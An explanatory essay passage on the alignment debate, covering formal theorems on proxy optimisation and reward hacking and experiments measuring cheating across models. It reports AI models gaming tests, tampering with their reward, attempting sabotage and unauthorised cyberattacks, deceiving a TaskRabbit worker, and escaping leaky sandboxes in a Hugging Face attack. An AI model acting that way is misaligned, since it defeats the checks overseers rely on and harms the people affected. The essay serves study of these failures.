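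Großmann first argues that alignment has no well-defined target. People want different things and change their minds, and AI systems may influence what they want. It can also be unclear what counts as "intended". If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers would presumably have been pleased. If transformers later did serious harm, someone could look back and call the system that invented them misaligned. Großmann argues that people must state an intention in advance, because otherwise they can blame misalignment for almost any bad result. His warning also applies to Gates's sentence, because counting every unwelcome outcome as a failure to do what the designers "intended" makes the argument nearly impossible to refute.

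Second, he argues that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites mathematical limits on checking such systems, and evidence that training relies on imperfect proxies. He replies to people who consider perfect alignment unnecessary that many uses don't require it, but that rare failures add up over millions of uses and may spread if the system can copy itself.

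This part of the paper's argument doesn't support a claim as strong as its title. Großmann acknowledges that his mathematical results concern worst cases and that developers can solve narrow problems. A proof that no method can check every possible system doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will survive everything either, but they can make its collapse very unlikely.

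Finally, Großmann claims that aligned systems could still do harm together. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but performed worse on ethical criteria. All the models had been trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its model Claude. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore support his advice to test groups of agents as well as single ones, but they don't show that perfectly aligned agents would do harm together.

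Großmann is closer to Russell than his title suggests. Russell had written in the Facebook thread that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. He proposes a machine that remains uncertain about what people want, while Großmann puts more trust in continuous monitoring and in making society better able to withstand mistakes.

### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

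LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and remains as unconcerned about an AI takeover as he was in 2019. He told Manyika that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but "we will still be their boss". He doubts that large language models will reach that level. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that at a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he rejected the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people could lose control of advanced systems.

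LeCun does think that current systems have safety problems. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said on 1 April that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions and that this "might be dangerous". The following month, French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* described him as believing that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". Russell worries instead about a machine that foresees the consequences of its actions very well but has the wrong objective.

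The Hugging Face attack did not change LeCun's mind. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, he called such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", but that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". His description of the agents is compatible with METR's, because a system can carry out its task in a way that its developers didn't want, which is also how the alignment argument describes the problem.

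His explanation is harder to reconcile with his 2019 argument that people clever enough to build very powerful machines would not be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. He now says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about the companies, the attack is evidence against his earlier argument, even if better engineering would have prevented it.

On 12 October LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's systems were not clever enough to control humanity. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He had already compared AI to jets in the Facebook thread, where he gave early jetliners that lost their wings as an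 example of the mistakes to expect with any new technology.

Bengio, who tried to mediate in 2019, has changed his position much more. At the time he was unafraid of the research challenges and thought such machines were "not for tomorrow", but by 2023 he was publicly warning of the danger. In January, Fortune (2026) described his work on a "Scientist AI", which would make truthful predictions without having goals of its own or pursuing any objective in the world. LeCun, by contrast, wants to give machines better objectives and firmer guardrails.

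## Mathematical results for and against the argument

Several theorems show that a powerful optimiser with an incomplete objective will eventually do harm, but each depends on conditions that real systems may not meet. A 2020 theorem appears to show that most machine learning does not have this problem, but it is much less reassuring about the reinforcement learning that developers now use to build agents.

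### When leaving something out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's informal remark about omitted variables into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She can't write them all down, so she gives a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and resources are limited, so beyond some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The robot keeps raising its proxy score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

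Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above that value, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so it would not have settled.

A small example has two attributes, *x* and *y*. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, the proxy is √*x*, and *x* + *y* is at most 10. The square roots give diminishing returns, like the logarithms in the factory example.

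| *x* | *y* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.72 | 0.28 | 3.12 | 3.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The robot starts at (2, 5) with three units unused. Adding them to *x* raises both the proxy and the true value. After that, each additional unit of *x* takes away a unit of *y*, and the true value falls, slowly at first. It drops below its starting level only when *y* is nearly gone.

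As in the factory example, the shared budget causes the fall. With separate supplies, the robot could raise *x* to 10 and leave *y* at 5, for a true value of 5.40. The fall also depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were *x* + *y*, maximising *x* would raise it from 7 to 10.

The final loss is modest here because *y* can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that for every level of true value *u*, however bad, the possible states at least as good as *u* form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If the condition holds, then for any *u*, the robot will end up at *u* or below whenever the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. Without the condition, there is no such guarantee.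 Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows.

For instance, suppose the true value is −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*), the budget is the same, and *y* can go below zero, as a bank balance can. At (5, 5) the true value is about −0.01. Maximising *x* lowers it to about −20 if *y* can fall to −3, and to about −148 if *y* can fall to −5.

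Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) mentions a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite evaluation signal must put too little effort into the qualities the signal omits.

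### What prevents the fall

The true value doesn't fall if the robot has to leave the missing attributes as they are. In the square-root example, *y* would stay at 5, *x* would rise to 5, and the robot would stop at a true value of 4.47. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be difficult in practice. A designer who can't list everything she cares about will find it hard to tell a robot to leave all of it alone.

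She can also keep changing the proxy. At (2, 5) she would gain more from another unit of *x* than from another unit of *y*, so she tells the robot to raise *x*. At (5, 5) another unit of either is worth the same to her, so she stops the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates like these improve the true value if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot might waste resources, she can be sure of losing nothing only if she switches it off immediately.

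This result supports LeCun's 2019 claim that people can correct a bad objective when harm appears. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, the result holds only if the robot does not hinder the human from adjusting the proxy. The instrumental-incentives argument gives a reason to doubt that a very capable system would meet this condition.

### When nobody can hack a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. They compared *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

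*J*proxy(π) > *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) < *J*true(π′),

where *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and no improvement on the proxy can ever make the true result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally. If, for each room, the robot either cleans it or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

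Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen, but every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot can freely vary the probability of each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

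The condition is so strict because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights and later actions usually counting for less. If the proxy's weights are even slightly out of proportion to the true ones, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Suppose two activities are each worth 1 to the owner, but their proxy rewards are 1 and 0.99. Doing one more unit of the first and 1.005 fewer of the second raises the proxy reward by about 0.005 and lowers the true reward by 0.005. Considering only policies with close to the maximum proxy reward does not help, because changes like this are still possible among them.

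But a loss of 0.005 hardly matters, so interviewees who told Gates that perfect alignment is not needed could accept this theorem. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts good behaviour that a system would never discover. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward may rank solving climate change below a clean plate, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified.

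*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, defines reward hacking more loosely. It starts from a baseline policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the baseline. With (2, 5) as the baseline in the square-root example, ending at (10, 0) is reward hacking but ending at (9, 1) is not. Under the stricter definition, the proxy is hackable simply because it ranks (9, 1) above (5, 5). The looser definition also allows more positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired reward function cannot be hacked in this sense.

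A machine with a correct objective can still make bad plans if it predicts the world wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the 2022 theorem to this case. It shows that an imperfect world model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if the machine can choose from a large set of them. LeCun's proposed machines would plan with a learned world model, so good guardrails would not be enough to make them safe. The paper also calculates how far ahead a machine can plan while keeping such mistakes below a chosen size.

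### How much the designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A result counts as a catastrophe if it falls below a threshold no higher than what people would get from an untrained system, which is useless but too incompetent to do much damage.

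Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and on simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Designers can forbid any trick they have thought of, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

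Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can bring about only some outcomes, which the designers can't identify beforehand. The proxy therefore has to pick out enough safe outcomes for at least one of them to be achievable. The minimum number of bits is

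(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))]

where *a* is the chance that a given outcome is achievable, *s* is the share of outcomes that are safe, and *v* is the required chance of a safe result.

Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, the agent can achieve one in a billion, and the designers want a 99% chance of safety. The formula then gives about 6.5 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it concerns what people want. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large figure by supposing that each outcome might take terabytes to specify. In the simple case, a terabyte per outcome would mean that fewer than one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) was safe. This may be true if an outcome is a complete record of future events, since almost any random record would be nonsense, but nobody knows how to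 measure the safe fraction.

The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Machine learning works largely because similar cases tend to have similar answers, so this assumption is a serious limitation. Marklund and colleagues prove another version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the amount of information could still be enormous. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

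Weaker agents do better in the same model. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can improve on the untrained system by optimising even a proxy with very little information, provided it does so only gently. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It supports the case for moderate optimisation, but designers would have to know when to stop optimising.

### A theorem in favour of ordinary machine learning

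Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, asked why so few people who build AI systems worry about alignment. They thought one reason was that the usual definition covers every unforeseen result of a technology, which would make cattle farming misaligned because cows produce methane.

They proposed counting only *strategic* misalignment, in which a system that is still learning changes the world to increase its reward. They call misalignment *agnostic* if the world changes only after the designers release a finished system. Their example is Netflix, whose recommendation system learned viewers' tastes from data and only later led to binge-watching.

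The formal definition uses a *buffered environment*, such as a simulator, that separates the learner from the real world, and a *verifier* that labels each sequence of events as acceptable or not. A learner is non-strategic if it learns inside the buffer and the policy it produces there leads to acceptable sequences with at least a chosen probability.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that all "learning from data", including image recognition and training a language model to predict missing words, is non-strategic. The learner's answers do not affect which examples come next, and the verifier checks only the examples. The learner's answers therefore cannot make an acceptable sequence of examples unacceptable.

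The proof is sound, but it establishes little about whether a system does what its designers intended. A program that labelled every tumour as harmless would pass, because the verifier does not check the labels. Still, the distinction gives Gates's computer-vision researchers, who were among the most sceptical, a reasonable defence, because their systems make mistakes but do not learn to change their environment to get a better score.

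The result for reinforcement learning is much weaker. If a system learns in a simulator, people can check a random sample of what it does. If they find nothing wrong in a large enough sample, bad sequences are probably rare, as in the earlier calculation about testing. This assumes that people can recognise a bad sequence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they always can, and imagine a chatbot whose goal is to make people happy and which does so by gradually making them less intelligent. They call reinforcement learning in the real world "not safe categorically".

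They warned about a method that resembles how developers build today's agents, in which a company trains a good product on data and then improves it by reinforcement learning. To show how this could go wrong, they described self-driving cars rewarded for safety, comfort and driving at the legal speed. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive off at exactly the speed limit, because nobody had specified that people should be able to use them.

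*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, using reward signals that they have designed or learned from data. The 2020 proof covers the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It covers reinforcement learning only if the training takes place inside a secure buffer and people can judge the results. LeCun complained that the sandboxes around the agents that attacked Hugging Face were leaky, which suggests that developers can't take a secure buffer for granted. So the proof contradicts the alignment argument less than it first seems to, and its authors share the worry about the systems that now act most independently.

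### Proofs that nobody can check every system

Other recent results concern whether people can verify that a system is aligned. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property for every possible input is *undecidable* for sufficiently general systems, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. For simpler feed-forward networks, the problem is solvable in principle but NP-hard, so in the worst cases the time needed probably grows very rapidly with the network's size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no general method can always decide whether a sufficiently expressive system's next action will cause harm.

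These theorems weaken the objection that developers will test systems before releasing them, but they do not rule out proofs about particular systems. Programmers routinely prove that a given program will eventually stop, although no method can decide this for every program. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, defines them as showing that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". Developers can sometimes change the problem by building a system that is easier to check.

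*The Alignment Trap* (2025), by Yao, claims that real safety rules contain more information than any feasible neural network could store, and that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. But if an agent had to store every rule to be safe, human pilots and surgeons would probably be unsafe too, since their brains are also finite. We trust them with dangerous work because they can cope with most situations and other people can correct them.

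### Do trained networks maximise their reward?

Many of these theorems describe a system that finds the best possible plan for its objective, and a trained network may work very differently. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network's weights, so that actions followed by a high reward become more common. The network doesn't need to represent the reward or aim at it. If *CoastRunners* had stopped counting points after training, the boat would presumably have kept circling, because its weights would have been the same.

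Marklund and colleagues accept much of this objection. Developers often stop training early and release the system with fixed weights, and such a system is "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective" when people use it. They say researchers still need to work out when such systems are safe.

The objection most weakens the theorems that depend on optimisation continuing to the end. In the square-root example, training that stopped at (6, 4) would leave a true value of 4.45, almost the maximum. Developers of language models also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses training with such a penalty and finds that the loss from using a proxy depends on how the proxy differs from the true reward, which helps explain why aggressive optimisation does more harm. Experiments are needed to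 determine how far real training goes before the true result gets worse.

However, training still favours behaviour that scores highly, whether or not the network aims at the score. Skalse and colleagues asked only whether a higher proxy score could come with a worse result, and did not assume that training finds the best policy. Their theorem therefore holds despite the objection, although it doesn't establish how likely or how serious such a result is.

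Showing that networks don't maximise their reward is not enough to refute the alignment argument, because such networks may still have the inner alignment problem. For example, a network may remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal there, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

Some systems do optimise explicitly after training. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model produces several answers and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Großmann cites 2025 work in which Khalaf and colleagues found reward hacking in this setting too. The theorems also apply more directly to LeCun's proposed planner than to the language models he wants it to replace.

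## Experiments on whether more capable systems exploit their objectives more

More capable systems exploit a mistaken objective more in some experiments and less in others. If the alignment argument is right, they should exploit it more, because harder optimisation widens the gap between a proxy and the designers' goal, and greater intelligence does not close it. Interviewees who expected normal development to solve the problem were in effect predicting less exploitation. The result depends largely on what the experimenters changed, since a stronger optimiser, a better proxy and more careful training can all count as progress in AI but affect reward hacking differently.

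### Stronger agents with a mistaken reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, directly tested the claim that harder optimisation widens the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. Their four simulated tasks were controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxies for these tasks, each differing from the true reward in a known way. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and then scored the agents on both the proxy and the true reward.

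In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In one of them, the agent controls a car merging onto a busy motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of the traffic. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

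In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. Tests on slightly smaller networks would have given little warning, which weakens the objection that developers will test systems first. Pan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer could not have found the bad proxies just by checking that they tracked the goal.

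The same results give some support to people who think perfect alignment is not needed. Four of the nine proxies included the right concerns but weighted them wrongly, and the true reward fell with only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the problem, and the true reward fell with four of them. The factory example also showed small losses from wrong weights and large losses from omissions, but nine proxies are too few to establish a rule.

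Two of the five failures are also debatable. In the epidemic task, the larger network introduced restrictions early and so kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. It did badly only because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see signs of infection. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, which was the patient's expected costs. Many doctors would have preferred the treatment that the larger networks chose.

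### How far developers can push a learned reward

Developers of language models often use a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also tested whether optimising harder for such a proxy widens the gap between it and the true objective. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models.

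The true score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the true score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

*R* is the improvement in the true score over the original language model. The distance *d*, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *α* sets how fast the true score improves, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

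Larger reward models had a lower *β*, so the language model could move further before its true score fell. With best-of-*n* sampling, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where it equals *α*²/4*β*. Halving *β* therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the height of the peak, if *α* stays the same. Here is an example with invented values and *α* = 1:

| | Smaller reward model (*β* = 0.2) | Larger reward model (*β* = 0.1) |
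|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 2.5 | 5 |
| True score at the peak | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Answers needed to reach the peak | About 1,400 | About 200 billion |

Nobody would generate 200 billion answers to one question, so in this example the better proxy makes overoptimisation irrelevant in practice. This result supports interviewees who expected better tools to solve the problem. But reinforcement learning can move a model much further than sampling can, so developers who use it may still optimise past the point where true performance peaks.

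Gao and colleagues also tested whether a more capable language model would have a smaller gap between its proxy and true scores, comparing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap was nearly the same. Greater capability therefore made little difference to the gap, whereas in the traffic task it hurt performance a great deal. Perhaps the larger traffic networks could find a strategy that the small ones could not, while both language models could already write any kind of answer the reward model overrated, but this is hard to tell from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

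Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which suggests capability can help a system learn what people want.

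People who expect normal development to solve the problem might hope that developers can simply collect more human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. The best achievable improvement was roughly proportional to

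√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, which is the square of Gao and colleagues' *d*. If *K* is smaller than log *M*, developers are wasting some of their data. If it is larger, they gain nothing more and risk overoptimisation.

Because of the logarithm, the achievable improvement grows very slowly with extra feedback. Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise it by less than 3%. To double the improvement, developers would have to raise the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. However, developers can use the result to estimate when to stop optimising, which a defender of moderate optimisation needs to know.

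### Rates of reward hacking across model generations

The early experiments used small models, so they can't show whether today's best models exploit their objectives more than their predecessors did. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure this, mostly with programming tasks in which a model can pass the tests without doing the work. They test whether more intelligent systems are more likely to do what the person who set the task wanted when they could either do that or merely satisfy the proxy.

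*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 54.0% of one set, despite prompts meant to discourage it. But the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less improvement from one version to the next.

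*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used tasks that models could complete honestly. Its results for five models suggest that greater capability goes with less cheating:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

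The two benchmarks' results may not conflict. A model that can complete a task honestly has less need to cheat, so capability should reduce cheating on possible tasks without necessarily reducing it on impossible ones. If so, the low cheating rates are reassuring about routine work but not about work at the limit of a system's ability, where people will most want to use highly intelligent systems.

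How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as its capability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had the highest exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that V3 had a rate of only 0.6%. The review calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer any general effect of scale from differences between models, because they also differ in their training, design and prompts.

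*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the idea that reinforcement learning is partly responsible. Researchers trained models in a setting that allowed cheating, then gave them ordinary programming problems. Reward hacking increased after fine-tuning on examples and again after reinforcement learning, and 5–40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The paper also reports that larger models were more vulnerable, but the models compared all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this is little evidence about the effect of size.

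A model must also find a loophole before it can use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to the word game *Wordle* where a model could look it up. Models often needed several games to discover this. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this version of the game. They may have been better behaved, or they may never have found the solution. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tried to separate knowing about a loophole from using it. In its programming tasks, reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only once a model could describe how to exploit the scoring. Models trained to follow instructions were better at describing exploits, but their safety training partly stopped them from using these exploits.

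That finding bears on Brooks and Mitchell's argument that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant. Models that understood how the tests differed from the real task could exploit the difference, and whether they did depended on other training. Russell had made much the same point about a machine with a fixed objective. But the finding also gives some support to his critics, since developers were able to train models not to exploit the difference.

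### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

The conclusion that misspecification is dangerous would be more convincing if learning to cheat also made a system behave badly in other ways. Anthropic researchers tested this in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with people who had malicious aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

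The experiment tests both the inner alignment problem and the danger. No objective rewarded sabotage, so the model did more than literally pursue its score. The researchers could keep cheating from leading to sabotage by preventing the cheating itself, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

The last of these, *inoculation prompting*, means asking for bad behaviour during training in order to prevent it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that learn from examples. If some of the examples contain code that works only on the given tests, the developers add a request for that kind of code to the prompt. A model that then writes such code is following an instruction, so training does less to teach it to cheat when nobody has asked it to. Requests that were better at producing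 the bad behaviour before training were also better at preventing it afterwards.

Other experiments suggest that the remedy is incomplete, although they used different kinds of bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version applied earlier in training. After models had learned to give risky advice, their average rate of misaligned answers was 21% with the treatment and 49% without it. On other subjects the rates were 17% and 41%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models trained on insecure code can still misbehave when the instructions at the start of a conversation resemble those used in training. A developer who tested such a model without such instructions could wrongly conclude that the treatment had worked.

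Anthropic has since trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production tasks that the company knew were hackable. In simulations, this model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. It seems to have learned to aim at its reward, which trained networks don't necessarily do. Anthropic chose the tasks for their flaws, so the experiment shows what bad objectives can produce rather than what a careful developer should expect.

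### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that ordinary research will solve the problem. It asked whether AI agents could correct ten faults in other models, including reward hacking, deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The study tests whether developers can use capable systems to improve training and help close the gap between what they intend and what models optimise.

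For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Their score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

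For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

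A second experiment used a weaker model to improve a stronger one, which makes it more relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten faults. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

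These results are impressive, but they fall short of a solution. In some runs on sycophancy, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that appears to encourage reward hacking. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

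The study also contains evidence for the alignment argument. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, as the argument implies for a narrow proxy. When they worked on several, the improvements did carry over, so a broader proxy helped a lot. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating.

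The most important limitation of Chen and colleagues' study is that somebody had already identified and measured all ten faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks whose results people can't easily check. Even if no agent tried to sabotage this research, automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be confident in a system that was still misaligned. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work of this kind. Their study therefore strengthens the case that normal development can fix faults people know how to measure, which is much of what Gates's interviewees had in mind, but it doesn't test whether normal development can fix faults that are hard to detect.

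### Criticism of how researchers design these experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by twelve authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

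Summerfield and colleagues criticise studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in unjustifiably human terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the TaskRabbit website into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the anecdote often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

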